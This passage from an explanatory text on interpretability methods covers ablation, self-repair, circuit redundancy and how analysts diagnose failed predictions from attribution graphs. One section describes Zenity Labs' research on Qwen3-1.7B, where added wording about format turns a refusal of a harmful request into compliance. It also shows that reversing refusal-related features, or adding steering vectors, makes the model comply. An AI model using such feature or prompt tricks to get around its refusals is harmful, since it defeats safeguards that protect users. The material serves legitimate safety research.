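Both of these ablations could be special cases, since one concerns a narrow task and the other removes a whole layer. Rushing and Nanda instead ablated individual heads on the full training distribution and found self-repair in various model families and sizes. The repair was imperfect, because later components didn't fully restore the head's direct effect. It was also noisy, varying significantly between prompts and sometimes overcorrecting.

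If compensation exceeded the loss, the effect of the ablation would have the opposite sign from the prediction. In the A-B-C example, D restores 80% of the 1.5 lost from the logit. If D had a weight of 1 to the logit instead of 0.6, it would add 2, so ablating A would raise the logit by 0.5.

Normalization can also restore part of an ablated effect, even when no other component changes its output to compensate. Suppose the logit is the sum of the normalized entries of the earlier vector (3, 4), so it starts at $0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4$. Removing the first entry with the denominator frozen leaves 0.8, a loss of 0.6. If the model recomputes the denominator, the second entry grows from 0.8 to 1.0, and the loss is only 0.4, a third smaller.

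Rescaling reduces the loss only if the rest of the vector also raises the answer's logit. If the second component lowered the logit instead, rescaling would increase the loss from 0.6 to 0.8. To measure the contribution of normalization, an analyst can repeat the ablation with the denominators frozen and compare the results.

It is unclear how far these findings apply to features. Ablating a head removes everything it writes, while ablating a feature removes one direction from an MLP's output. Many feature experiments also freeze attention, which prevents backup heads from changing where they read. Kamath and colleagues suspected this kind of compensation on the "Aunt Sally" prompt. Even with attention frozen, a backup head could respond to changes in the content it reads, and so could later MLPs. But the three head studies don't establish how often a transcoder feature has a backup like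 D.

### How few connections matter individually

Senthil Kumar measured how much single ablations miss, using graphs whose nodes are attention heads and whole MLPs, so the results don't directly concern features. The method, *Circuit Condensation*, further trains a model so that one behaviour depends on fewer edges. It repeatedly removes the weakest edges and trains a small set of added weights to reproduce the original model's outputs through the remaining edges. Senthil Kumar applied it to four behaviours in eight models, then ablated the surviving edges one at a time and all together. Each ablation replaced the activity an edge carried with activity from a similar prompt that has a different right answer.

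Removing the whole circuit was usually devastating.

| Median accuracy | Intact | Circuit removed | As many random edges removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Induction | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| Completing Python docstrings | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |

Chance accuracy on the first task is 0.50. In the median circuit, only 2.5% to 15% of edges, depending on the task, lowered accuracy by at least 0.05 when removed individually. In comparable circuits from the models without this training, the median was 0%. In condensed circuits with at most eight edges, however, every edge mattered individually.

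The 0% figure doesn't prove redundancy. Suppose 40 edges each add 0.1 to the right answer's logit, which exceeds the alternative's by 2. Removing any one edge reduces that lead to 1.9 and leaves the answer unchanged, but removing all 40 reduces it to −2 and makes the answer wrong. This happens even though the edges' effects on the logit add up exactly and no edge compensates for the loss of another.

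Senthil Kumar also ran two more direct tests in the condensed models. First, he tested every possible subset of edges in 19 circuits with at most 13 edges. Eleven had no smaller subset that preserved the behaviour, but in one 12-edge circuit, three edges were enough. He then measured the interaction between every pair of edges in 48 circuits. Every circuit had at least one interacting pair, and the median number of interacting partners per edge was 7.4. These interactions don't necessarily indicate redundancy, because edges that only work together also interact.

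The backup name movers show why methods that examine only the intact model can miss redundancy. On the indirect object identification task, condensation kept all three primary name movers but dropped three of the eight backups. Senthil Kumar suggests that rankings computed on the intact model may give backups little weight. An attribution graph has the same limitation because it also comes from an unperturbed run.

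Redundancy can also make the circuit that researchers find depend on how they search for it. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The circuits copy a token from earlier in the prompt, and the researchers found them by repeatedly removing the edges with the smallest effects. Prompts with common tokens produced circuits with different edges than prompts with rare tokens, but the researchers found no reliable evidence that the computation differed. In the models above 70 million parameters, the edges shared across most token-frequency bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

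Removing a single edge may have little effect because the computation can take a redundant or compensatory route. If paths P and Q are each sufficient, a search that ablates edges one at a time can discard P because Q remains, and it then has to keep Q. A small change in the prompts might lead it to keep P instead. An attribution graph avoids this particular problem and can include both paths, because it doesn't build its edges by successive ablation.

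### Combining removal with restoration

Chen, Zhu and colleagues describe connections as logic gates in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. A component that needs all its inputs is an AND gate, one that needs only one of them is an OR gate, and one whose response grows with each input is an ADDER gate. The linear reading of an attribution graph assumes every gate is an ADDER, so it underestimates the effect of ablating a single input to an AND gate and overestimates the effect for an OR gate.

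Removing inputs can't identify every gate, but combining removal with restoration can. Noising starts with a normal run and replaces some of its activity with activity from a run on a corrupted prompt, which lacks the information needed for the answer. Denoising starts with the corrupted run and restores some of the normal activity. The expected results for a component with two equal inputs are as follows.

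| Gate | Corrupt one input in a normal run | Restore one input in a corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| AND | The effect disappears | Nothing returns |
| OR | Nothing changes | The full effect returns |
| ADDER | Half the effect disappears | Half the effect returns |

Chen and colleagues build one circuit by noising and another by denoising. They classify edges found only by noising as AND, edges found only by denoising as OR, and edges found by both as ADDER. The two circuits need to be about the same size, because if the noising circuit is much larger, some ADDER edges will appear only there and be misclassified as AND.

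Chen and colleagues tested this classification on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small by removing one or two edges into the same component. At AND gates, removing one edge had about the same effect as removing two. At ADDER gates, removing two had a significantly larger effect. Removing one edge from an OR gate did little, but this is weaker evidence because noising had already failed to select those edges. They also report that OR gates typically connect backup paths for the same function. These results concern edges between model components.

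An analyst could apply the same idea to features, with the Dallas prompt as the normal run and the Oakland prompt as the corrupted one. If two parallel groups of features represent "Texas", replacing either group on the Dallas prompt might leave "Austin" as the output, while inserting either group on the Oakland prompt might be enough to produce "Austin". The error nodes could also carry the information, in which case replacing both groups would still have little effect.

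Restoration doesn't easily find a backup component that is normally inactive. D's normal activation is zero, so restoring it to that value can't supply the missing 1.2. The analyst has to ablate A, record which components become active, and then repeat the ablation while holding those components at their normal values. In the example, when D is held at zero, the logit falls by the predicted 1.5 instead of 0.3.

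The number of possible joint ablations grows quickly with the size of the graph. A graph with 300 nodes has 44,850 pairs, and testing every subset is impossible. Grouping the features into ten supernodes leaves only 45 pairs and 1,024 subsets, which makes the search practical but hides redundancy within each group. Larger ablations also disturb the model more, so they need a random control of the same size.

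### Whether a null result refutes the graph

A path can contribute information to an output without being necessary for it. If someone cuts a hospital's mains electricity, a backup generator can keep the lights on, but the mains was still powering them beforehand. Philosophers call this preemption, where one cause produces an effect and prevents a backup from producing it. Chen and colleagues mention preemption as a pitfall for incomplete circuits.

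In the A-B-C example, D compensates when A is ablated, as the generator does when the mains fail. A did contribute through B and C on this prompt, but the experiment refutes the prediction that ablating A would lower the logit by 1.5. The graph is still valid as a record of the unperturbed run, but an analyst who uses it to predict interventions has to add D.

Chen and colleagues describe an older definition of completeness, which requires a circuit and the full model to give similar outputs even when both lose the same components. The graph and the model both give a contribution of 3 when nothing is removed, but removing A lowers it to 1.5 in the graph and 2.7 in the model. The graph is therefore incomplete by this definition, even though it describes the original run correctly.

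An analyst could use this argument to excuse any failed prediction, because an unchanged output fits two explanations. Lindsey and colleagues note that when effects after the patching range differ from the graph's predictions, a predicted direct effect may be real but outweighed by mechanisms missing from the graph, or a predicted multi-step effect may not exist in the model.

Measurements inside the model can help distinguish compensation from other explanations. If ablating A lowers B to 1 and C to 1.5 while the logit hardly moves, the path responds as the graph describes and something after it or beside it is compensating. The fall in C is the important evidence, because constrained patching nearly guarantees the fall in B. The analyst should then be able to find the compensating component and recover the missing effect by holding that component fixed.

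If C stays at 3, the case for the path is much weaker, but C could still have a backup of its own. Holding C's other inputs at their normal values tests this. If C still doesn't fall, redundancy can't explain the result, and the graph is probably wrong about the step from B to C.

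## How analysts find the cause of a failed prediction

When an intervention contradicts an attribution graph, the easiest explanations to check are a flawed experiment and a misread graph. Either can make an accurate graph look wrong, and ruling them out takes less work than finding a difference between the replacement model and the original.

### Flaws in the experiment

A badly chosen patching range can hide a real effect, because patching overwrites some or all of the knock-on effects inside the range. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the source feature is in layer 1 and the range runs to layer 5. A layer 3 feature that acts mainly through layers 4 and 5 will then seem to have no effect.

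Ending the range at layer 2 would let the later MLPs respond, but the analyst would no longer change what the source feature writes at layers 3 to 5. Every range leaves something out, so a feature's entire effect is hard to measure, and a null result from one range is weak evidence against a graph. The evidence is much stronger if the effect is also missing for every other range that ends before the intermediate features.

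Double counting causes the opposite symptom, an effect that is too large. Suppose layer 2 writes a signal of 1, layer 3 copies whatever layer 2 wrote, and layer 4 copies whatever layer 3 wrote. A CLT can represent all three writes with one feature that writes 1 at each layer. An analyst who tries to ablate the feature by subtracting 1 at every layer as the model runs gets the result in the last row.

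| Signal written | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Correct ablation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Subtracting 1 at every layer | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 |

Layer 3 copies layer 2, so it has already fallen to 0 when the analyst subtracts another 1. This takes layer 3 to −1, which layer 4 then copies. The analyst meant to remove the feature but has in effect reversed its sign. Constrained patching prevents this.

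### Choosing the steering factor

On the "National Digital Analytics Group" prompt, the graph has a route to "DAG" through a supernode labelled "say _A", which represents saying A as the second letter. Multiplying this supernode by −1 had only a minor effect on the "DAG" logit, but multiplying it by −5 had a visible effect. Ameisen and colleagues attribute the weak effect at −1 to the supernode's size (one feature, compared with six in "say D_") and to its indirect influence on the logit, through the "say DA" supernode.

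Multiplying a feature's activation $a$ by $m$ changes it by $(m-1)a$. The change is $-2a$ at a factor of −1 and $-6a$ at −5, so if the model responds linearly, the effect at −5 should be three times the effect at −1. A much larger increase would suggest that something crossed a threshold between the two factors.

More generally, Ameisen and colleagues suspect that they need large factors because their experiments capture only part of each mechanism. For example, when they add a feature that was inactive on the prompt, they often set it well above its typical activation. They also find many features with similar roles in the same graph, and think each contributes only part of one component of the mechanism.

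If an analyst's supernode includes only some of these contributors, a large negative factor can compensate for the missing ones. Suppose a signal comes from several equally strong features and the supernode includes a fraction $p$ of them. After steering, the remaining signal is

$$p\,m + (1-p)$$

which is zero when $m = -(1-p)/p$. With half the features in the supernode, a factor of −1 does what ablating all of them would do. With one feature in six, ablation leaves 83% of the signal, a factor of −1 leaves 67%, and removing the signal takes a factor of −5. The "say _A" result fits this pattern, but doesn't show that five similar features exist. A better test would be to find the missing members and ablate the whole group at a factor of 0.

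An intervention may also need a large factor because an error node carries most of the signal, because a parallel path supports the answer, or because the feature doesn't matter and the model is reacting to an unnaturally large disturbance. Reporting the model's response at several factors is more informative than reporting only the factor that worked.

Choosing the patching range with the largest effect, as Ameisen and colleagues do in their case studies, can also make a feature with no real role appear to have one. Suppose each range has a 10% chance of showing an apparent effect for such a feature. With ten independent ranges, the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65%. The real chance would be lower because neighbouring ranges give similar results, but trying several steering factors raises it again.

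One remedy is to run the same interventions on control features. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) compared its chosen features with random ones active at the same position. Ablating random features occasionally harmed the model's performance, but multiplying them never improved it. In these experiments, an improvement was therefore better evidence of a feature's role than a decline. In a case study, the analyst would have to repeat the search over ranges and factors for each random feature, then compare its best result with the chosen feature's best result.

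### Misreadings of the graph

A supernode can omit members because the dictionary splits a concept into more features than the supernode's label suggests. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but found none. In the largest CLT, almost half of the "during" features were active on only one of the prompts, while one feature in the smallest CLT was active on six. An analyst who copies a supernode from one prompt to another may therefore ablate features that are inactive on the new prompt and miss the ones that matter.

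Grouping can also combine features that should be separate. If two members of a supernode push a target in opposite directions, steering them together may have no effect on it, even though each edge is correct. Ameisen and colleagues generally want the members of a supernode to promote each other and to have effects of the same sign. An analyst can check this against the signed edges before running an intervention.

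If an intervention has an effect but the graph shows no path for it, the software may have removed the path. Default pruning keeps the nodes responsible for roughly 80% of the influence on the output. Each deleted node is weak, but an intervention that changes many of them can have a noticeable effect. An unpruned graph can also be incomplete, because for long prompts the software may compute incoming edges only for the most influential nodes and count the others as errors. Hanna and Ameisen limited their graphs to 7,500 feature nodes. If a feature lies outside such a limit, the analyst has to compute its incoming edges before concluding that nothing leads to it.

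When a prediction has the wrong sign, the analyst has often read an influence score as if it showed direction. Ameisen and colleagues describe computing these scores either by taking the absolute values of the edges or by setting negative edges to zero. A feature that strongly suppresses the answer ranks high under the first method and, if its only edge is negative, scores zero under the second. An analyst who picks this feature from the first ranking and expects ablation to weaken the answer will see the answer get stronger, as the negative edge implies.

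Labels cause subtler failures. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the final 9 in "36+59", the model answered 91 instead of the expected 92. That expectation assumed that the other final digit, 6, would replace the 9, which the label "final digit 9" doesn't imply. They warn against taking such numerology too seriously.

Interventions later in the same calculation also spread out the model's answers instead of producing another exact sum. Reversing the lookup-table features for 6 + 9 spread the answers over a range of 5. Reversing the features for a sum ending in 95 spread them over a wider range. Ameisen and colleagues think this wider range may come from features that track a sum of about 92. Predicting that the model would lose the last digit but keep the approximate size would have fitted these results better than predicting any particular number.

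Addition also gives an unusually clear example of a mislabelled feature. When Ameisen and colleagues looked only at ordinary text, they thought a feature that detects 6 + 9 detected any sum ending in 5. An analyst with the wrong label would expect the feature to be active on 7 + 8 and might blame the graph when it wasn't. Running all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 shows exactly when the feature is active, but for most concepts, analysts can't list every input. They can at least test the label on new examples chosen to contradict it.

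### Separating the remaining causes

If the experiment and the reading are sound, the analyst can repeat the intervention, holding more of the original model fixed each time. Suppose the graph predicts that an ablation will lower a logit by 1.5, but the logit falls by only 0.3. The numbers below are invented, and every run uses the same patching range.

| Run | Fall in the logit | Increase over the previous run |
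|---|---|---|
| Original model, free to respond | 0.3 | |
| Attention patterns frozen | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Normalization denominators also frozen | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Errors also held at their old values | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| Linear reading of the graph | 1.5 | 0.2 |

The analyst holds an error constant by replacing an MLP's output with the transcoder's output for the new input plus the error from the unperturbed run. If the analyst does this at every layer after the patching range and also freezes attention patterns and normalization denominators, the original model becomes the local replacement model. Only feature thresholds can then explain the remaining gap of 0.2.

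The increases add up to the mismatch of 1.2, and in this example changes in attention account for half of it. The shares can depend on the order of the steps, because changing attention also changes the inputs to later MLPs and therefore their errors. The analyst can repeat the runs in another order to see how much the shares change.

Analysts can get more evidence by shrinking the perturbation and by ablating several features together. The next table shows how each test usually changes the mismatch between prediction and result. For the small perturbation, the mismatch is relative, because the predicted and measured effects both shrink towards zero.

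| Cause | Freeze attention | Hold errors at old values | Use a very small perturbation | Ablate jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention moved | Disappears | Remains | Remains | Not diagnostic |
| Denominators changed | Remains | Remains | Remains | Not diagnostic |
| Error node changed | Remains | Disappears | Remains | Not diagnostic |
| Transcoder has the wrong slope | Remains | Disappears | Remains | Not diagnostic |
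| Feature crossed a threshold | Remains | Remains | Disappears | Effects may not add up |
| Another path compensates | Shrinks if the path needs attention to move | Shrinks if the transcoder missed the path | Disappears if the path has to switch on | Effect exceeds the sum of the single ablations |

Analysts can compare an intervention's effects with attention frozen and with attention free to change. Freezing attention removes the mismatch only if a change in attention caused it. In the multiple-choice example about World War II, Ameisen and colleagues could change Haiku's answer to "C" by activating the "correct answer" features on option C, but not when attention was frozen. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) studied vectors that researchers add to a model's activity to stop it refusing requests. It found that freezing all attention scores reduced the vectors' performance by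 only 8.75%, so attention mattered little for how well they worked. When attention does matter, QK attributions can suggest which features changed it.

Holding errors fixed removes the mismatch whether an error node changes or a transcoder has the wrong slope, because a wrong slope produces an error that changes with the input. The unperturbed graph helps distinguish these causes. If the error node was large and had strong edges to the target, the transcoder was probably missing part of the computation. If the error was close to zero, the transcoder matched the MLP on the prompt but responds differently to changes. Holding errors fixed one layer at a time can locate the MLP responsible. Replacing errors with those from another prompt tests what information they carry. In one case mentioned in the discussion of the LessWrong post *what is the functional role of sae errors*, patching only the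 sparse autoencoder errors raised the logit of an alternative verb.

Analysts can compare small and large perturbations to help distinguish a wrong slope from a threshold. If a small perturbation of size $\epsilon$ changes the original model's output by $s\,\epsilon$ and the graph predicts $g\,\epsilon$, the ratio of measured to predicted effect is $s/g$, so a wrong slope gives the same relative mismatch at every small size. A threshold has no effect until the perturbation is large enough to cross it.

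Steering feature A in the running example shows both patterns. Ablating A should cause a drop of 1.5. In the third column, feature C has a threshold of 2. In the fourth, it has no threshold, but the original model responds 25% more strongly than the graph predicts.

| Steering factor for A | Predicted loss | Loss with a threshold | Loss with a wrong slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.019 |
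| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.9 |

At a factor of 0.9, the threshold causes no mismatch, but the wrong slope already makes the prediction too small. Attention, normalization, errors or a transcoder can each cause a persistent mismatch by changing the slope, so the analyst still needs the other tests to choose between them.

A mismatch that disappears when the perturbation is small is slightly ambiguous. If a head gives nearly all its attention to one word, a small change in scores has almost no effect, but a large one can shift its attention to other words. This looks like a threshold effect, but the analyst can tell the two apart by freezing attention. Many models also use low-precision arithmetic, whose rounding errors can hide the effect of a very small perturbation, so analysts do better to test a series of sizes than a single tiny one.

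An analyst can test for redundancy by ablating features separately and then together, and comparing the effects on the logits rather than on the model's answer. A joint effect larger than the sum of the separate effects suggests redundancy. This could happen on the Dallas prompt if the Texas route and its shortcut can each support "Austin".

### A refusal in Qwen3-1.7B

Zenity Labs, a security research team, applied some of these tests to refusals by the small open-weight model Qwen3-1.7B. The work appears in its *Appendix* to a study of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. In one example, the model refused a harmful request but complied when the user added a few words about the answer's format. Refusals started with "I" and compliant answers with "Certainly", so the team built graphs that explained the difference between the logits of those two tokens.

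In the graph for the refusal, a "say I" feature had the strongest effect against "Certainly". The team multiplied this feature, and several that feed into it, by −1.

| Reversed feature | Response |
|---|---|
| "Say I" | Complies |
| "Regret" | Complies |
| Feature without a label | Refuses |
| "Say sorry" | Refuses |
| "Disclaimer and copyright" alone | Refuses |
| "Declare" alone | Refuses |
| "Disclaimer and copyright" and "declare" together | Complies |

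Surprisingly, reversing the unlabeled feature changed nothing, even though it had a stronger edge to "say I" than the "say sorry" feature did. Zenity Labs observed that the unlabeled feature is active in many contexts and cautiously assumed that it has no direct connection to this prompt's topic.

The published probabilities suggest another explanation. Before any intervention, "I" had a probability of 91.8%, so "Certainly" had at most 8.2%, and the logit for "I" was at least $\ln(91.8/8.2) = 2.42$ higher. After the team reversed "say I", "Certainly" had 59.0% and "I" had 6.2%, so the logit for "Certainly" was 2.25 higher. The intervention therefore changed the difference between the two logits by at least 4.67.

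Reversing a feature changes its activation by twice as much as switching it off. If the effect is linear, switching "say I" off would move the logit difference half as far as reversing it, which is not quite enough for "Certainly" to overtake "I". Steering an earlier feature can't push "say I" below zero, so an intervention that acts only through "say I" shouldn't make "Certainly" more likely than "I". The null result for the unlabelled feature would then be consistent with the graph, and the result for "regret" would need explaining. "Regret" presumably also acts by other routes. Recording the logits after each intervention would test this.

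The same uncertainty affects the pair of features that changed the response only when both were reversed. The features could be redundant, but two independent effects would give the same pattern if "I" led by 2.5 and each reversal reduced the lead by 1.5.

Zenity Labs did not find out why the extra words about format made the model comply. The graph for the compliant answer contained features related to lists, but reversing them left the model compliant, so the words must have acted through another path or had a backup path. The team left this for future work.

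In the team's other example, the prompt already included a refusal by the model. The user then tried again, and the model partly complied. The graph suggested a chain from the "I" of the earlier refusal, through a supernode of "I" features and then a "bridge" feature, to the "say I" feature at the end of the prompt. Doubling the bridge feature produced a strong refusal. Multiplying the "I" supernode by 1.2 only added disclaimers, and much higher factors produced unintelligible text.

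Zenity Labs suspected that error nodes were the cause. The bridge feature received significant input from errors around the "I" supernode, so the readable features might supply too little of its input to cause a full refusal. The graph's overall scores, 0.79 for completeness and 0.28 for replacement, make this plausible, since most of the influence on the output came from error nodes rather than tokens. But the team did not hold those errors fixed or replace them, and it warned that the bridge feature might only correlate with the route the model actually uses.

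The different steering factors may be a simpler explanation. If the "I" supernode supplied half of the bridge feature's input, multiplying the supernode by 1.2 would raise that input by only 10%, while the other intervention doubled the bridge feature's activation. Unless negative inputs nearly cancelled the positive ones, the graph would predict a much weaker response. A fairer comparison would raise the bridge feature by the amount the supernode's edges imply. If that also produced only disclaimers, there would be no contradiction for the error nodes to explain.

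### Planning features that matter for "an" but not for "a"

Hanna and Ameisen tested more systematically whether five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, plan a word before writing the article in front of it. For "Someone who handles financial records is", the model should continue with "an", because the word after it is "accountant". The graphs contained features for the planned word, which fed into features for saying "a" or "an".

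If the model uses the planning features to choose between "a" and "an", ablating them should make the right article less likely. This happened when the right article was "an", but ablation had almost no effect when it was "a". Likewise, multiplying the features by 5 on prompts the model had got wrong produced large improvements for "an" and almost none for "a".

Both articles had about the same number of planning features, so a lack of features to ablate does not explain the failed prediction on the "a" prompts. A faulty intervention method does not explain it either, since the method had large effects on "an".

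Hanna and Ameisen think that planning matters mainly when a model has to override its default answer. "A" is more common than "an" in English and was correct for 353 of their 458 examples. The two smallest models always chose "a", and the larger ones may need planning features mainly to choose "an" instead. The graphs partly support this. When models correctly chose "an", a larger share of the total influence passed through the planning features than when they chose wrongly. For "a", the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction.

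The outcome measure may exaggerate the asymmetry. Hanna and Ameisen recorded changes in probability, and a probability close to 1 hardly moves. Lowering a logit lead by 1 reduces a probability of 0.98 to 0.95, but one of 0.60 to 0.36. However, this effect doesn't easily explain why multiplying the features also failed on the "a" prompts that the models got wrong, where the probability had room to rise. A default that makes planning unnecessary is therefore the more likely explanation, though the experiments didn't isolate and remove the default.

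Hanna and Ameisen also tested whether the planning features acted through the intermediate "say a/an" features, as in the graph. An "accountant" feature might instead promote "an" directly because its decoder vector happens to point towards that logit. They repeated the interventions with all other features frozen, so that only direct effects remained. Ablating the planning features then did less harm, and multiplying them lowered performance as often as it raised it. Direct effects alone therefore can't explain the original results, and other features carry much of the influence. Because the experiment froze all the other features at once, it only suggests that the "say a/an" features are the important ones.

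### Rhymes that change without a plan

Hanna and Ameisen's work on rhyming couplets shows how a feature can pass one causal test and fail a stricter one. Earlier research on Claude 3.5 Haiku had found a "rabbit" feature that determined the last word of a line and also shaped the words leading up to it. In the Qwen-3 models, Hanna and Ameisen found features for rhyme sounds at the end of the first line. They multiplied these features by −3 and added the features for a different rhyme at 7 times their activation on another couplet. They chose both factors by manual search.

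In the larger models, the second line then ended with the new rhyme about 40% of the time. The same models rhymed correctly only about 60% of the time without intervention, so the features clearly influenced the rhyme. An analyst who stopped here might have labelled them "planning" features.

But planning should also change the earlier words so that they lead up to the new rhyme. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original and the steered second line. They then steered the model towards the new rhyme on each version and compared how often it succeeded. If the earlier words in the steered line had led up to the rhyme, the model should have succeeded more often with that line, but it did about equally well with both.

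This failure is easy to miss because the intervention did change the intermediate words. A simple before-and-after comparison would have shown different wording and a different rhyme, which is what a plan would also produce. Hanna and Ameisen concluded that the models choose a rhyme ahead of time but do little to prepare for it, although results for the two largest models leaned slightly towards planning.

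The rules for finding rhyme features missed a fair number of them, which could have weakened the result because the steered model may have received only part of the signal it normally uses. But the features they found were enough to change many of the rhymes, so the missing ones could explain the weak result only if they matter much more for preparing the line than for ending it.
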